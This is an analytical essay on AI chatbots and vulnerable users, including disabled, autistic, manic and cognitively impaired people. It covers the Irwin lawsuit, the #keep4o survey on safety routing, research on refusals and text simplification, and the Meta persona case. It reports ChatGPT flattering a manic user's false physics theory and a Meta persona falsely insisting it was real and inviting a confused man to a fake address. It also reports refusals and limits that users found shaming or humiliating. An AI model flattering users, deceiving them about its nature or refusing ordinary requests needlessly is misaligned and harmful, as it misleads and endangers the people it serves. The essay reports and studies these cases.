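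That diagnosis is the best evidence that ChatGPT contributed, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was the only cause. Irwin had also lost a five-year relationship, been depressed and stopped sleeping. Sending hundreds of messages a day may have been an early symptom of his mania as well as making it worse. His mother later asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong, and it listed six failures, including not bringing him back to reality sooner. His lawyers present this list as an admission, but it is weak evidence because ChatGPT had readily agreed with Irwin about physics and would probably agree with his mother about its own failings.

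The case for firmer limits doesn't depend on ChatGPT being the only cause. Irwin repeatedly expressed doubts, and ChatGPT responded with more praise. Telling him that the theory was wrong and explaining why would not have been paternalistic, because he had asked whether it was sound and that was the true answer.

His lawyers also point out that OpenAI already knew how to make ChatGPT decline requests. It would refuse to reproduce the text of a copyrighted book, but in their account it never questioned the impossible physics, suggested that he see a professional or told him to use it less.

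It is less clear whether the router would have helped. OpenAI's example was a user in acute distress, but Irwin spent much of May elated and writing about energy curves. A detector that looks for sadness or talk of suicide could easily miss that. The number of messages was a better warning sign, and so was a note ChatGPT had saved about him. The note recorded a "severe emotional low", "deep depression" and the founding of a new field called "Temporal Engineering".

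The part of the note that his lawyers quote doesn't mention autism, and most of the weaknesses they say ChatGPT exploited are ones anyone might have, such as wanting to save a sick grandfather. A rule triggered by two days of almost continuous messages would have applied to him whatever his diagnosis, while a rule that made ChatGPT more cautious with autistic users would have restricted a great many people and might not have applied to him.

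Irwin's suit was one of seven filed in California in November 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists the claims as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. Irwin wants damages and changes to the product. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and told Steakin that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

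In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the grouping. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, which it expected to join the same proceeding. No court seems to have ruled on Irwin's claims.

Disabled people are on both sides of this dispute. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes what is reportedly the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) appears to cover the same suit, in which the man alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

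### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) has the most detailed evidence of what other users lost. Duchesne and Xu belong to the "keep 4o" campaign and use the model as an accessibility aid, which they disclose on the second page. They also publish their code and ask readers to look for bias. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware, and added a follow-up survey in February 2026.

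The researchers recruited through the #keep4o hashtag on X and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. After screening for attention and experience with the models, they had 645 responses, 421 from people still using GPT-4o. They sent the follow-up to disabled respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, and half of them, 110 people, replied.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
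|---|---|---|
| 78 autistic users | They could communicate naturally without "translating" | 87% |
| The same 78 | Predictable patterns reduced their mental effort | 54% |
| 256 current users with a disability or health condition | They lost necessary support at a critical moment | 55.1% |
| 165 current users without one | The same | 35.2% |
| 110 people in the follow-up | Newer safety limits left them feeling shamed or disempowered | 81% |
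| The same 110 | The limits led them to contact other people | 3% |

The question about lost support was whether people had avoided GPT-4o during a difficult moment because they were worried about routing. So some of them lost support without being routed at that moment, because they couldn't predict what would happen and stayed away. Among current users, 86% felt they had to censor themselves. Respondents said that routing happened when they shared personal feelings (92%) and during creative writing (71%), a much wider range than acute distress, but they couldn't check what had triggered it. The survey also includes problems from 7 August, so its figures partly reflect the temporary loss of GPT-4o and the ordinary router, which OpenAI introduced before safety routing.

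An unexplained switch could be very unsettling for someone who finds small changes of tone hard to interpret. A user with a familiar way of asking for help with a phone call might get a reply in a different voice that suggests seeing a therapist, and wonder what she had said wrong. Among the autistic users, 71% expected to have to resume masking if GPT-4o disappeared. Duchesne and Xu argue that the model helped because it stayed the same. But in their own data, far more autistic users valued not having to translate than valued predictability, so the reason may be slightly different. A newer model could perhaps also spare users from translating, although all 80 people who answered about trying GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it didn't meet their needs.

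The evidence about ADHD is thinner. The report's text gives no separate results for ADHD, although it mentions that some people used GPT-4o for help with planning and getting started. Carik and colleagues' study of Reddit posts shows that people with ADHD had built daily routines around ChatGPT well before the router existed. A reply in a new style could disrupt such a routine even if the advice were just as good.

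None of these percentages can represent disabled users in general, because people who lost something are more likely to join a campaign. People who were content with GPT-5, or whom GPT-4o had harmed as Irwin says it harmed him, had little reason to follow #keep4o. Suppose that 1,000 disabled people used GPT-4o and 100 of them lost support at a critical moment. If 22 of those 100 answered the survey but only 18 of the other 900 did, 55% of the 40 respondents would report lost support, even though the true rate is 10%. A larger survey that recruited people the same way would have the same problem.

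The comparison between disabled and other users is also uncertain. Duchesne and Xu report that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p < .001), but the test assumes that both groups joined for similar reasons. They advertised the survey partly as being about accessibility, which may have attracted disabled people with strong feelings about losing support.

They also suggest that GPT-4o's benefit is comparable to that of antidepressants. This comparison doesn't work because drug trials randomly assign people to receive a drug or a placebo, while the survey shows only a correlation. People who said they relied more on GPT-4o also tended to report more improvement in their lives, and reliance accounted for 8.4% of the variation in reported improvement.

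In the survey, about 141 disabled users said they had lost support when they needed it, and about 89 said the limits had left them feeling shamed or disempowered. Even without knowing how common these experiences are among all disabled users, a company can ask whether it could have avoided them.

### Five phases of a refusal

The study *Beyond the Single Turn* helps explain where such feelings come from. It surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. It argues that a refusal begins with what the user expects and continues after the conversation ends.

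| Phase | What users described | What participants advised |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | News stories and friends led one man to think of ChatGPT as a friend | List the risks at the start, as on a medicine label |
| Trigger | One man remarked that a single drink now tired him, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice | Ask what the user means, and respond according to the level of risk |
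| Wording | Open refusals felt shaming, while changes of subject felt distancing | Avoid blame, acknowledge feelings and let the user keep talking |
| Referral | Advice to take a walk ignored one woman's disability | Offer suitable local services and a choice between them |
| Aftermath | One man later decided that ChatGPT had been right, while another user turned to Gemini | Check in afterwards and help the user reach a person |

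For the second phase, one professional described how clinicians judge suicide risk. They ask whether the person intends to act, has a plan and has the means to carry it out, and they become more concerned with each yes. Routing is cruder because a message either goes to the other model or doesn't.

The woman with the disability had seen both open refusals and refusals that blend into a normal reply. Her first open refusal made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer open refusals because she could tell that something she had written had "tripped" the system. She described the blended ones as "camouflaged" and said they polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. She is only one person, but her experience supports stating refusals openly. It also suggests that the shame came more from the implied accusation than from the openness.

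She liked a message from another chatbot, Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." The message doesn't blame the user, but it's untrue if the company has ruled the topic out. An honest version could be just as kind: "I won't advise you on this, because I could be wrong and you could get hurt. You haven't done anything wrong by asking, and you can keep telling me about it."

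Referrals caused the clearest disagreement. The professionals generally supported them, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will react to anything else a model writes. But one thought that a crisis number alone could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". A user who received an unneeded suggestion to see a doctor felt "infantilized". The disabled woman was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because a call can bring the police to the door. Another man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, was angry when ChatGPT sent him for help but later thought it had been right.

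A referral's value therefore depends largely on whether the person can use it. One professional suggested asking whether the user would be more likely to contact 988 or a text line. This gives the person a decision to make and offers an alternative to someone who finds phone calls difficult.

Another professional made a more troubling suggestion, that a chatbot could check whether the user had called anyone, relying on the user's wish not to disappoint it. Like Kaspar's "Ouch", this would play on guilt, here towards a program that can't be disappointed. The chatbot could instead ask, "Did you get through to anyone?" and offer another number if the answer was no.

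The study is too small to show how common any of these reactions are. Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support, and the researchers chose participants for their use of chatbots or their profession, not for being neurodivergent. The survey took place in August 2025, before the safety routing began. Users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Both averages are close to neutral, even though most of the examples came from online complaints.

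### What notice, consistency and choice would have cost

If real crises are rare, even a good detector will mostly switch harmless conversations. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from someone in crisis, and that the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 999 harmless messages, about eleven for every real one it catches. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's blog post doesn't give the real ones. But they show why switched replies have to suit people who aren't in crisis, since those people will usually be the ones reading them.

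Telling the user about the switch would have been the easiest change. Routing overrides her choice of model for her own good, which is paternalistic, and doing so without telling her also conceals it. ChatGPT could have put a line above the reply: "A different model is answering this message because it seemed to be about distress. You can continue as before."

One objection to a notice is that people would learn to word their messages to avoid the switch. But some users were already censoring themselves without a notice, and they had to guess what to avoid. A more serious objection is that someone in Irwin's state might take the notice as proof that others were trying to silence his "AI brother", as he called ChatGPT. Careful wording would reduce that risk but not remove it. A hidden switch carries a similar risk if he notices that ChatGPT sounds different.

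Consistency is harder to judge. The switch could change both the form of the replies and the limits on what the model would say, when only the limits needed to change. OpenAI could have kept the same layout, level of detail and direct style while making the model less willing to confirm a delusion. The 87% of autistic users who valued not having to translate were describing a way of communicating that doesn't require flattery.

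But continuity was also part of what went wrong for Irwin. When he reopened ChatGPT on 26 July after about two months away, it used its saved memories to greet him as "you glorious maniac". A familiar voice might have persuaded him that his theory was wrong when an unfamiliar one could not, or it might have kept him attached to the chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested which is more likely. It would be sensible to keep the style steady and be much more careful about which beliefs the model remembers and repeats.

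Letting users opt out of the router would have had the greatest downside. In the follow-up survey, 94% said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use if it meant no router. Many of them were probably competent to make that decision. But Irwin left hospital against medical advice at the height of his illness, and he would surely have signed a waiver too. A soft paternalist could respect a waiver from someone who is well and still interfere during a manic episode, when the choice is no longer substantially voluntary. A waiver also can't cover harm to others, such as when Irwin squeezed his mother tightly around the neck during an argument.

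Letting users turn off switching only for creative writing or everyday sadness would avoid much of this danger, because ChatGPT would keep its checks for suicide plans and for days of almost continuous use. Users could also set their own limits while they are well. In January, when Irwin was sending 20 messages a day about code, he might have agreed that ChatGPT should stop and suggest calling his mother if he ever sent 300 in a day. That limit would have restricted him more than the router did, but he would have chosen it. In the follow-up survey, 62% of respondents would accept unobtrusive safety messages in place of the router, but only 18% would accept having a conversation passed to a human.

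The same reasoning applies to the retirement. Of the people still using GPT-4o, 90% wanted a binding promise that it would always be available, and 67% wanted OpenAI to release it publicly. The promise would have obliged the company to keep running a model that plaintiffs in a growing number of lawsuits call defective. A public release would have let anyone run it without safety limits. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would have carried much less risk, especially with the safety checks still on, and would have let autistic users move one routine at a time.

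## Simplified explanations for people with intellectual disability or dementia

Whether someone with an intellectual disability or dementia can understand a waiver or a warning often depends on how simply the assistant explains it. But simplifying a text can remove facts the reader needs to make a decision, and it can make the assistant sound as if it is talking to a child.

### Easy language

Easy language, or Easy Read, follows fixed rules meant for readers with intellectual disability. *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* quotes Inclusion Europe's definition, which calls for simple words and sentences, explanations of difficult words and clearly visible text. *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?* adds large print, extra white space and pictures.

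Writers of simplified text have no single agreed set of rules. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) found 20 different guidance documents across 29 studies. Some of the advice may be wrong. The UK Department of Health tells writers that "repetition is better than variety", but *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell, 2019) cites a study by Fajardo and colleagues in which repeated nouns and verbs were associated with worse understanding.

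The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for websites, gives broader advice in its 2021 guidance on cognitive and learning disabilities. It recommends clear words, literal language and short blocks of text. It also advises designers to explain anything the text only implies, offer an alternative to numbers, help users avoid and correct mistakes, make human help easy to reach, and never rely on the user's memory. An assistant's simply worded reply can still fail by that standard if it depends on something the user read five messages earlier.

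### What a simple version leaves out

Suppose an assistant has to explain some tablets for swollen legs. The table uses an invented medicine with invented figures.

| Original | Easy version | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| These tablets will probably reduce the swelling in your legs. | The tablets make your legs less swollen. | A probability: they may not work |
| Take one every morning, unless you are vomiting, because losing more fluid could make you ill. | Take 1 tablet every morning. | An exception and the reason for it |
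| If you also take tablets for blood pressure, see the nurse after a week. | See the nurse after 1 week. | A condition: some readers needn't go |
| About 1 person in 10 feels dizzy on standing up, and about 1 in 100 faints. | You may feel dizzy. | Both frequencies, and any mention of fainting |

If the easy version leaves out the condition, some readers will make an unnecessary trip. Leaving out the exception is much worse, because a reader who follows the easy version exactly will take a tablet even if she is vomiting.

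The assistant can follow the rules of easy language without any of these losses. It could write, "Are you being sick? Then do not take the tablet. You could lose too much water. Call the nurse." For the side effects, it could write, "Think of 100 people who take these tablets. 10 of them feel dizzy when they stand up. 1 of them faints." Keeping the reason may also help, since Buell cites another study by Fajardo and colleagues in which familiar connectives, such as "because" and "but", helped readers with intellectual disability draw inferences.

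This makes the text longer, and a longer text is harder to remember. Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask "Have you been sick today?" each morning before it reminds her about the tablet, so she doesn't have to remember the exception.

Language models can also drop some of a word's meanings when they simplify. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that simplified language makes models' definitions less likely to reflect a word's different senses. A patient who has learned only that "positive" means "good" could mistake a positive cancer test for good news.

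### How much general readers gain

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of simplification by a language model. The Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original texts, simplified ones or both. The 31 texts covered six areas, including medicine, law and finance. A Gemini model simplified them using a prompt that other Gemini models had revised over 824 rounds.

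Those models scored each simplification for readability, then subtracted 1 point for a loss of detail, 2 for a missing claim and 4 for a factual error. The penalties did not depend on how an error would affect the reader. In the tablet example, leaving out the exception about vomiting would lose no more points than leaving out the tablets' colour.

Participants who could look back at the text answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with the simplified version and 44.3% with the original (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.6 to 6.3 points). Guessing would have produced about 20%. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 points. In the three examples with the biggest improvements, the simplified text was longer than the original because it kept most of the technical terms and explained them. At least for these readers, adding explanations seems to have worked better than cutting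 text.

Readers' confidence also rose, even in biology and literature, where Guidroz and colleagues don't report better scores. They conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. An assistant will therefore learn more by asking "What will you do if you are sick tomorrow?" than by asking "Is that clear?"

Two-thirds of the sample described themselves as extremely confident with complex written English, and the paper doesn't report participants' disability status. The trial shows a modest benefit for general readers, but it doesn't show whether readers with intellectual disability would benefit more, less or not at all.

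### What readers with intellectual disability understood

In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified texts with the intended readers. They recruited 18 adults from an Austrian educational programme for people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without cognitive impairments, most of them current or former students. Each person read 12 German texts on a tablet. Some were originals, some had been simplified by trained experts, and some had been simplified by mBART, a language model much weaker than today's.

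Readers with intellectual disability answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the other readers answered 92.8% correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, since each question had four options. Readers with intellectual disability found the expert versions easiest and the originals hardest, but the differences were small. For the other readers, the expert versions were clearly easier than the originals, and the automatic versions seemed slightly harder than the originals.

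The gap between the groups was far larger than any improvement from simplification. One reason may be memory, since the typical reader with a disability could repeat four or five digits in sequence, compared with seven in the other group. Another possible reason is that some readers didn't read the text at first. A few had recorded speeds of thousands of words per minute, and they seem to have skipped the originals more than the simplified versions. Simple text may therefore help partly by making people more likely to start reading.

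The comparison also leaves out the most serious fault of the automatic versions, which is that they omitted the answers to some questions. Säuberli and colleagues therefore removed 9 of the 48 questions from the results for those versions. This kept the model's results from improving because it had deleted difficult material, but the remaining scores show only how well people understood what was left. A reader of the easy tablet leaflet could score full marks without learning about fainting.

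Buell tested the effects of wording and human help separately. Sixty adults with intellectual disabilities read a text about food and health in either simple or complex wording, with or without someone to explain it. The simple text suited a reading age of eight or nine and the complex text suited a university student, although Buell had modelled both on documents the Department of Health published as "easy read". Participants answered questions ranging from which foods give you energy to what someone with a broken arm should eat.

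Neither simple wording nor a helper made a significant difference. But Buell planned the trial around a very large effect (f = 0.56, where researchers usually call 0.40 large), so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit that was still worth having. People with a helper did significantly better with the simple text, which suggests that the two may work best together. The trial also excluded 12 volunteers who couldn't read a beginner's text and would need speech or pictures instead.

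The wider literature is no more conclusive. The studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed had a median of seven participants with intellectual disabilities. People said they valued Easy Read, and many valued having someone go through it with them, but no study showed a significant gain in knowledge that was clearly due to the format. Poor materials may partly explain this. Analyses of existing Easy Read documents found an average reading age of 13 to 14, above the recommended age of eight cited in the review.

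An assistant could do some of what a helper does, such as defining a word or giving an example when the reader asks. But more explanation isn't always better. In one small study in the review, spoken help lowered comprehension scores in 17% of cases.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) involved readers with intellectual disabilities earlier, in training the model. The readers chose between two simplifications of a sentence. Training then made the model more likely to produce the chosen version and less likely to produce the other, with a setting that limited how far the model could change from its original version. This gives disabled readers an influence that usually belongs to experts. But readers don't necessarily understand the text they prefer, and Säuberli and colleagues found that difficulty ratings were the least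 reliable of their four measures for this group. A comprehension question after each choice would show whether the model was learning to produce text that readers understand, rather than text that only looks clear.

None of these studies set out to test people with dementia, and Wilson and colleagues excluded conditions that begin in adulthood. People with dementia may know difficult words but forget the start of the explanation, so rules for readers with intellectual disability may not suit them.

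### Elderspeak

Elderspeak is the sing-song, oversimplified speech that people often use with older adults. It typically has a high pitch, a slow pace, pet names, and "we" in place of "you", as in "Are we ready for our bath, sweetie?"

In 2009, Kristine Williams and her colleagues published a study of filmed interactions between staff and 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident resisted care was about 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal talk. Staff may slip into elderspeak when a resident is already upset, so this doesn't prove that elderspeak causes resistance. In a later trial in 13 nursing homes, Williams's team trained staff to avoid elderspeak, and both elderspeak and resistance fell, which makes a causal link more likely. Both studies concerned speech during physical care, which is very different from reading a chatbot's reply.

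Some features of elderspeak are useful. *Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia* describes a consent procedure for a lumbar puncture (spinal tap) that uses two of them, simpler sentences and extra explanation, but avoids the slow, high-pitched delivery. Staff say "image of the brain" instead of "CT scan" and repeat key words from one sentence to the next. For example, they mention side effects, then say that headache is the most common side effect, then explain how to ease the headaches. This kind of repetition seemed to hinder Fajardo's readers with intellectual disability, so it may not help both groups.

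A written reply can be condescending even though it has no vocal pitch. "It is 8 o'clock. Your tablet is in the blue box" is as simple as "Great job! Let's take our tablet now!", but it treats the reader as an adult.

Condescension can also affect which facts the reader gets. According to *How do Australian mental health services use easy read*, mainstream hospital wards mostly used Easy Read to keep patients calm by telling them about routines, and staff noticed that patients complied more. Services that regularly worked with people with intellectual disabilities used it to help those people make decisions. In *An empirical examination of the use of easy read health information* (2020), clinicians used Easy Read in only seven of the recorded health checks, while giving advice that patients hadn't asked for and sometimes resisted.

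"Take 1 tablet every morning" has the same fault, because it presents a choice as an instruction. If the assistant leaves out an alternative so that she will agree, it is manipulating her, and someone who finds other sources hard to read will have trouble noticing. The assistant could add, "You can say no to the tablets. Ask the nurse what else could help."

### Why Maria chose meat

In a care home, several people may ask for an explanation of the same event. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which a relative and a nurse both ask a robot why a resident called Maria chose meat. They may want different information, and different wording may suit each of them. The paper's experiments used relatives, residents and technicians.

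The robot keeps a log of events and their direct causes. When someone asks a question, a program uses the wording to identify the event and the type of person asking. It finds the latest matching entry and uses a prepared dictionary to turn it into a sentence. A small language model, Llama 3.1, then rewrites the sentence for the listener. Asked why Alberto had chosen from the menu, the robot told a relative that his therapy had finished and he hadn't eaten. It told a technician much the same, but added that the system had detected Alberto by facial recognition.

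Thirty people, mostly staff in a university electronics department, chose between four versions of each answer. In 72% of cases, they picked the version that drew on the log, the listener's role and the original question. They were only imagining themselves in the listeners' roles, so we don't know what real residents would prefer.

This robot couldn't have explained Maria's choice, because its log records the reasons for the robot's own actions. The only cause the sample log gives for her order is that the menu session had ended, so a fluent answer about her reasons would be a guess.

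The language model added guesses elsewhere, even though Galeas and colleagues say their method keeps explanations factually correct. In one case, a relative asks why the robot is moving around her father's room. According to the log, the robot had notified the therapist of a need and was looking for something else to do. The answer that 26 of the 30 raters preferred didn't mention the therapist and suggested that the robot might remind the father about his medication, which wasn't in the log.

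Suppose staff had recorded the real causes: the robot offered Maria two dishes, she said she liked beef stew, and her doctor had advised her to eat more iron. Not everyone would be entitled to know all three.

| Who asks | A suitable answer | What the robot keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | "You chose the stew this morning. You said you like it. Your doctor also wants you to eat more iron. Would you like to change it?" | Nothing |
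| Her son | "She chose it from two dishes. You could ask her about it." | The doctor's advice, unless Maria agrees to share it |
| Her nurse | "She chose the stew, which fits the advice to eat more iron." | Private remarks with no bearing on her care |
| A technician | "The menu program ran normally and saved the order." | Her health and her tastes |

The son's answer withholds a cause but doesn't invent one, unlike the comforting lies people sometimes tell relatives with dementia. Maria should get the fullest answer, in the simplest words, because it concerns her lunch and her health. But the design by Galeas and colleagues could easily give the professional a thorough explanation and the resident only a friendly sentence.

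Guessing someone's role from a question is also a poor way to protect Maria's privacy. The program identified the role correctly for 76 of 90 test questions, and anyone could pose as her child by saying "my mother". Galeas and colleagues suggest electronic badges and warn against mentioning sensitive information aloud in common rooms. If Maria asks at a shared table, the robot should offer to tell her about the doctor's advice later.

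### Helping someone decide, and deciding for them

The law on decision-making capacity offers a test of what a simplified explanation must keep. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information for a particular decision and to communicate the choice. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, which also applies in Wales, includes these rules:

1. People have capacity unless someone establishes that they don't, and a diagnosis alone can't establish it.
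2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed.
3. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity.
4. A person who understands an explanation in simple language, with pictures or by other suitable means, counts as understanding it.

Remembering the information for only a short time can be enough for a valid decision. For example, a woman with dementia may make a decision about her tablets at nine o'clock that is still valid even if she forgets the conversation by ten.

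Under the Act, the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice. English courts ask people to understand only the salient details. An easy version can therefore leave out how the tablets work, but it should keep the fainting and the exception about vomiting. If she agrees after reading only the short version, the explanation is at fault, and her agreement is weak evidence about her capacity.

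If a person can't make the decision even with help, the Act lets someone else make it in her best interests, taking account of her wishes, feelings and values. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said states should stop using mental capacity tests to take away this right. It wants people to be supported to make their own decisions instead of having others decide for them. Where nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not her best interests. Some governments read Article 12 less strictly, and the UK has ratified the convention but kept the Act.

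The committee's case is strongest for people who could decide with better help, because they can fail a capacity test when the information is poorly explained. It is less convincing for a man with advanced dementia who refuses his heart tablets because he thinks they are poison. Under the Act, a doctor could find that he can't weigh the information and treat him in his best interests. The committee would have supporters ask what he really wants. If he has always wanted treatment, he may be given the tablets under either approach. The approaches differ most when his refusal is clear and fits his lifelong views, but a doctor thinks treatment would be better for him.

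Both laws are written for people and governments, and neither gives an assistant authority to decide for a user. Both imply that the assistant should explain the choice in a way that suits the user, check what she has understood and try another way if necessary. If that fails, the Act suggests referring the question to whoever is responsible for her care, without declaring from a chat that she lacks capacity. Article 12 suggests asking whom she would like to help her and passing on her wishes in her own words. An assistant can do both by saying, "Would you like to go through this with someone you trust? I can write down what you have told me."

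If the woman with swollen legs understands the explanation and still refuses the tablets because they make her need the toilet, the assistant shouldn't keep repeating the benefits until she gives in. It could say, "That is your choice. Your legs may stay swollen. Please tell the nurse why you don't want the tablets, because there may be a different kind."

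## A Meta chatbot persona and a man with cognitive impairment

A short, plain reply can still do great harm if it is false. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, asked a chatbot on Facebook Messenger whether it was real. It replied that it was, and he died after setting out to visit it. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript.

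### The chat

Bue, as his friends called him, had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically but could no longer concentrate well enough to cook, even at home, and Facebook became his main social outlet apart from his wife and children. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away, so it is unclear whether he had dementia.

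The chatbot was a persona called "Big sis Billie". Users create most of the personas on Meta's platforms, but Meta created this one. The original version, from 2023, had the face of the celebrity Kendall Jenner and gave advice as an older sister would. Meta withdrew it within a year but kept a variant with a different face.

Bue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. According to his daughter Julie, every message the persona sent after that was flirtatious. Bue called the persona his sister and invited it to visit, so the idea of meeting was partly his own, but he never asked for romantic role play. His messages were often garbled, and he mentioned in them that he had had a stroke and was confused. When the persona said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested that they wait and meet first. The persona then offered to come that weekend. He said he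 could visit instead, and asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

On 25 March he packed a suitcase. Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city. Julie tried to dissuade him by phone, and Linda hid the phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening he jogged off towards the station, fell near a university car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

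The fall was an accident that could have happened on any errand, but the transcript leaves little doubt that Bue was hurrying to catch a train after dark to meet the chatbot's persona. His family had guessed that someone was luring him to New York to rob him, and they found the messages only the next day. Mill would have let them hold Bue back to warn him, as in his example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, but they didn't know that he was going to meet a chatbot.

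### Meta's rules and its response

Horwitz obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which staff and contractors used to decide what the company's chatbots could say. It placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. It also allowed false information, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". One example of an acceptable reply was the claim that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals.

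So the persona's answer to Bue did not break Meta's rules. Although the rules were detailed, they did not forbid a chatbot from inviting a confused man to a made-up address. This doesn't show that anyone at Meta wanted that to happen. Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. Meta had no comment on this.

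Meta also declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots claim to be real. It confirmed that the document was authentic, removed passages about romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them, and said it was revising the standards. When Horwitz published the story in August 2025, Meta hadn't changed the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Bue's death, the persona was still telling a Reuters reporter that it was real, and suggested a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, which covered scams and AI manipulation, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

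### Why the label wasn't enough

Meta labeled the chat with a line at the top that read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The persona's first few messages pushed this warning off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, near a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

For this label to protect Bue, he had to notice it, know that "AI" meant there was no woman, remember that while reading affectionate messages, and trust the label over the check mark and the persona's assurances. Impaired memory or judgement makes each step harder, but the label could also fail to protect other people. Linda, a retired nurse, replied "It's a what?" when her daughter Julie saw the messages and told her that Billie was an AI.

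The wording was also poor. A reader could take "Messages are generated by AI" to mean that a woman was using software to write to him. The second sentence warns about inaccurate messages but leaves out that the sender doesn't exist.

Repeating the label might help a little. Horwitz reports that New York requires chatbots to tell people at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not human. The whole transcript is about a thousand words, which most people can read in around five minutes. If Bue and the persona exchanged those messages in a few short sessions, the three-hour reminder would never have appeared. A notice at the start of each session would have appeared more often, but it would have been much like the label he already had.

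Bue found a better safeguard himself by asking. Asking doesn't depend on remembering an earlier notice, and it shows that the user is in doubt and wants to know. The persona could have answered clearly, "No. I am a computer program. There is no woman and no apartment. Please don't travel to meet me," and repeated this in the same words if he forgot and asked again. Julie thinks the truth would probably have deterred him. That seems likely, since he was hesitating at the time, but he was also determined enough to ignore his wife, both his children and the police, so nobody can be sure.

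The best objection to such a rule is that it would annoy people who enjoy role play and want a character to stay in character. The annoyance would be brief, because a persona can step out of the story for two sentences and then offer to continue. It matters less than giving Bue the answer he needed to decide whether to catch a train.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by having people with mild cognitive impairment chat with a harmless fictional persona that discloses it is an AI through a permanent label, a timed reminder or a plain answer when asked. The next day, they could ask each participant, "Is Billie a person? Could you visit her?" The second question matters more, because someone can repeat that Billie is an AI and still believe they could visit her.

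### Warnings and limits in use

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for an October conference on accessible computing, provides some indirect evidence. It covers 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment who used chatbots and apps for health questions, memory training or company. The researchers interviewed 31 of them. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative instead.

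Participants often saw warnings without understanding them. One woman got a message telling her to contact her family instead of dealing with something herself. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. She took the warning as an order, and would presumably have obeyed a mistaken one too. A man who learned that an app was recording him didn't know what that meant and felt uneasy. Meng and colleagues conclude that making a risk visible doesn't make it understandable, and that warnings need to be more concrete. For example, a warning that says "There is no apartment" is more concrete than one that says "AI".

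They also found that protective limits could be humiliating. One app wouldn't let a man with mild impairment change a reminder's time until a relative had approved the change by face recognition. Another man's system kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. He said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that the extra steps and restrictions were a "huge cognitive burden".

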